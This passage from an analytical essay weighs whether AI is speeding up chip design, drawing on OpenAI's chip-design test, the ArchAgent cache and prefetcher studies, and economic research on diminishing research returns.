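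It is not evidence that gains on commercial chips are growing. An average that includes zeros can double without any improvement in the best designs. Suppose the working designs of two models both score 0.8, but one model produces a working design in 40% of its runs and the other in 80%. Their averages are

0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The second model is more reliable, which saves money. But a company that can afford a hundred runs would keep only the best design, which might be equally good with either model.

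The area limit is also very generous. A core that is three times as fast and 12 times as large would do well in this test but would deliver only a quarter of the original's throughput per unit of area. Engineers designing commercial AI chips usually can't make that trade, because they have to fit as much computation as possible on a die of limited size.

Every model in the test started from the same old core, but on a commercial chip each improvement becomes part of the baseline for the next design. Scores on a fixed test could therefore rise with every new model even if the gains on each new product were shrinking.

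OpenAI acknowledges several limits of its test. Every model scored higher with new cores than with improved versions of the existing ones. OpenAI says this may be partly because the new cores could leave out features of the originals, such as performance counters and some instructions, that do little for speed on the test programs. It suggests requiring those features, tightening the area limit and checking the timing after physical synthesis, which accounts for the cells' positions.

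The rising scores also don't show that better chips lead to models that are better at designing chips. Jalapeño can't have raised the scores by training the models, because it only runs models that were trained using other chips.

### More effort for smaller gains

ArchAgent, the system that designs cache policies (rules for which data a processor's fast memory should discard), shows how much the size of a gain depends on earlier human work. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (*ArchAgent*, 2026) started from the code of Mockingjay, the best earlier policy on SPEC 2006, a standard set of programs. They used a simulator to measure the instructions completed per clock cycle, and compared every policy with LRU, a simple policy that discards whatever has gone unused longest.

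The table gives the improvement over LRU on two sets of programs.

| | Google's workloads, four cores | SPEC 2006, one core |
|---|---|---|
| Mockingjay | −9.5% | +7.0% |
| Best earlier policy | +2.9% (SHiP) | +7.0% (Mockingjay) |
| ArchAgent | +8.2% | +8.0% |
| Length of the search | 2 days | 18 days |

ArchAgent beat the best earlier policy by 5.3% on Google's workloads and by 0.9% on SPEC 2006. Its gain per day of searching was about 50 times as large on Google's workloads, though that ratio is rough because the two searches used simulations of different lengths. The gap is fairly clearly due to the baseline, which was much easier to beat on Google's workloads. Researchers had competed on SPEC programs for years, and existing policies already reached about 90% of the best possible hit rate. The best of those policies did worse than LRU on Google's workloads.

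The smaller result could still be a sign of the other kind of acceleration, in which equal gains arrive faster. Mockingjay had beaten its predecessor by a similar margin, 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues asked the creators of the earlier policies how long their work took, and calculate that ArchAgent achieved its gain three to five times as fast. However, ArchAgent began with the code those people had written, and engineers still had to check that its policy could be built in hardware and work out which changes mattered. This is also only one faster step, and to establish a trend, a later system would have to find the next 1% faster still.

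Some apparent gains are not real. An early ArchAgent policy seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3% without prefetching and 4% with it, but it benefited from a simulator flaw that dropped some memory writes and saved the time they should have taken. The false gain was several times as large as the real one, so automated results need careful checking before anyone counts them as part of a trend.

In August 2026, the researchers reported on a harder problem, improving prefetchers, which guess what data the processor will need and fetch it early. *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the rules of a 2026 design contest in which people had to improve the prefetchers for three levels of cache. Every design was measured against the same starting design, and the final test included programs that the designers had not seen.

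Within two months of searching, ArchAgent v2 beat the starting design by 3.8% but the winning human entry, BertiGO, by only 0.3%, so people had already found most of the improvement. The AI's design did better with a single core and slow memory, gaining 4.6% compared with BertiGO's 2.6%. With several cores it was about 1.5% worse, partly because those simulations were too slow to use until the last stage of the search.

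The search tried more than 12,000 designs in its first stage alone. Its best design kept improving, but the average proposal stayed close to the starting point, and Gonzalez and colleagues say the final design offers "limited novelty". A single evaluation could take 12 hours or more. A model with better proposals would need fewer attempts, but each would take just as long to test.

The 5.3%, 0.9% and 0.3% gains come from different problems, so the decline is not a trend either. The figures do suggest that AI gains less where people have already searched hard for improvements. But the first ArchAgent used Gemini 2.5 models, which are now well behind the best, so a current system might gain more than 0.9% on the same programs.

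### Eighteen times as many researchers

Economists have measured diminishing returns in chips over a much longer period. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their method divides progress into two parts:

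growth per year = number of researchers × productivity of each researcher.

Growth held steady at about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. If it took 18 times as many researchers to sustain that rate, each one contributed about an eighteenth as much. The number of researchers had to double roughly every ten years to prevent a slowdown. Clancy reviews this work and other evidence in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and describes a similar rise in research effort across varied fields.

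Rising difficulty does not rule out acceleration, however. The 43 years contain about 21.5 doublings in transistor count, and an 18-fold increase is about 4.2 doublings in researchers. That gives

21.5 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 5

doublings of transistors for each doubling of researchers. Forethought's estimate of r, which must exceed 1 for a loop to accelerate, is also about 5. The two measures are not identical, since Forethought uses computation per dollar and cumulative research, but they describe much the same history. Research on chips became far less productive per person and still paid off well for each doubling of effort.

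The number of transistors on a chip depends mainly on fabrication, so this history is weak evidence about the returns on design. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for how many architects or circuit designers were needed for each doubling that came from design.

The 18-fold figure has also drawn criticism from Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, who point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that it depends on what counts as one idea. Researchers became 18 times less productive if an idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but about 64,000 times more productive if it adds a fixed number, because a modern chip gains so many more transistors each year. The percentage is the more useful measure for a feedback loop, which depends on how many times better each chip is than the last.

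Their other objection is about which researchers to count. Large chip companies also do research that has nothing to do with transistor density. When Bloom and colleagues leave out research outside semiconductors, their own figure falls from 18 to 8. Guzey and colleagues then show how further assumptions could erase the increase:

| Adjustment | Growth in researchers per doubling |
|---|---|
| All research at the main companies | 18× |
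| Semiconductor research only | 8× |
| Half of that research now serves other uses, such as solar cells | 4× |
| The average researcher is less talented than in the 1970s | 1× |
| Older companies have become slower | 0.5× |

The last three adjustments are hypothetical, and Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the effort per doubling stayed constant. Their exercise shows that the exact number is uncertain and that something like 8 may be a better estimate than 18, but it gives little reason to think that chip progress got easier.

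A more recent reply, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), uses patents instead of transistors. It followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents for a given amount of research increased. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, but the growth that patents did not explain declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly argues that ideas may have become "harder to sell".

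That seriously challenges the claim that innovation as a whole is running out, but it matters less for chips. A patent can cover a tiny improvement, so a rising number of patents doesn't show that each doubling of transistor counts takes less work. AI agents could likewise produce thousands of small circuit changes, raising the number of ideas without making chips improve any faster.

AI could increase research effort far faster than companies could by hiring people. The chip industry took 43 years to double its researchers about four times, and a team that doubled its agents every year would match that growth in four years. The extra agents would still compete for simulators and factories, as ArchAgent v2's 12-hour evaluations already show.

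### Forecasts and what happened

Expectations among chip designers range from steady progress to much faster gains. Markov, the critic of AlphaChip, told Tom's Hardware that design automation is "just moving along the straight line". He notes that software took over routing, placement and logic synthesis in turn, although each had once seemed to need human judgement. On this view, language models continue an old trend. He gives the example of one small design step, turning an informal description of a chip's power wiring into a formal one, which used to take a couple of days and now takes a couple of hours.

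Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, thinks Jalapeño's nine months from first RTL to tape-out set a "new baseline" for the industry, replacing 18 months to two years. He says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that whether the time will fall further "depends on what you're trying to do". His forecast of one large step is more cautious than the prediction by Krishna and colleagues at Verkor that the most complex chips will take only 3 to 6 months.

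In February 2026, Gupta and colleagues still relied on people to check how much storage each ArchAgent design would need, and hoped that future systems would build such limits into the search. By August, ArchAgent v2 calculated the storage automatically and rejected designs that were too large, although people still checked the final one. Gupta and colleagues also observed that winning margins in cache design were shrinking. The 0.3% margin in the prefetching contest fits that observation, but the 5.3% gain on Google's workloads shows that margins can grow again on a new set of programs.

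Forethought predicted in 2025 that AI would automate software research before chip research. Results from the Jalapeño chip are at least consistent with this. AI made selected programs on the chip 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast but shrank its main circuits by only 10 to 13%. Forecasts of limits can also be wrong. For example, Fuchs and Wentzlaff wrongly assumed that 5 nm would be the last manufacturing process.

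Gonzalez and colleagues expect better models and better search software to bring larger gains more quickly. Rerunning the same contest with each new generation of model would test this, because the rules, the starting design and the human record are all fixed. OpenAI expects further improvements to AMD's graphics processor and CPU, starting from the most optimised versions. If its models found another 14% in the same graphics blocks, in five months or less, the gains would at least be repeating. A further gain of only 2 or 3% would suggest that the first round had already captured most of the available improvement.
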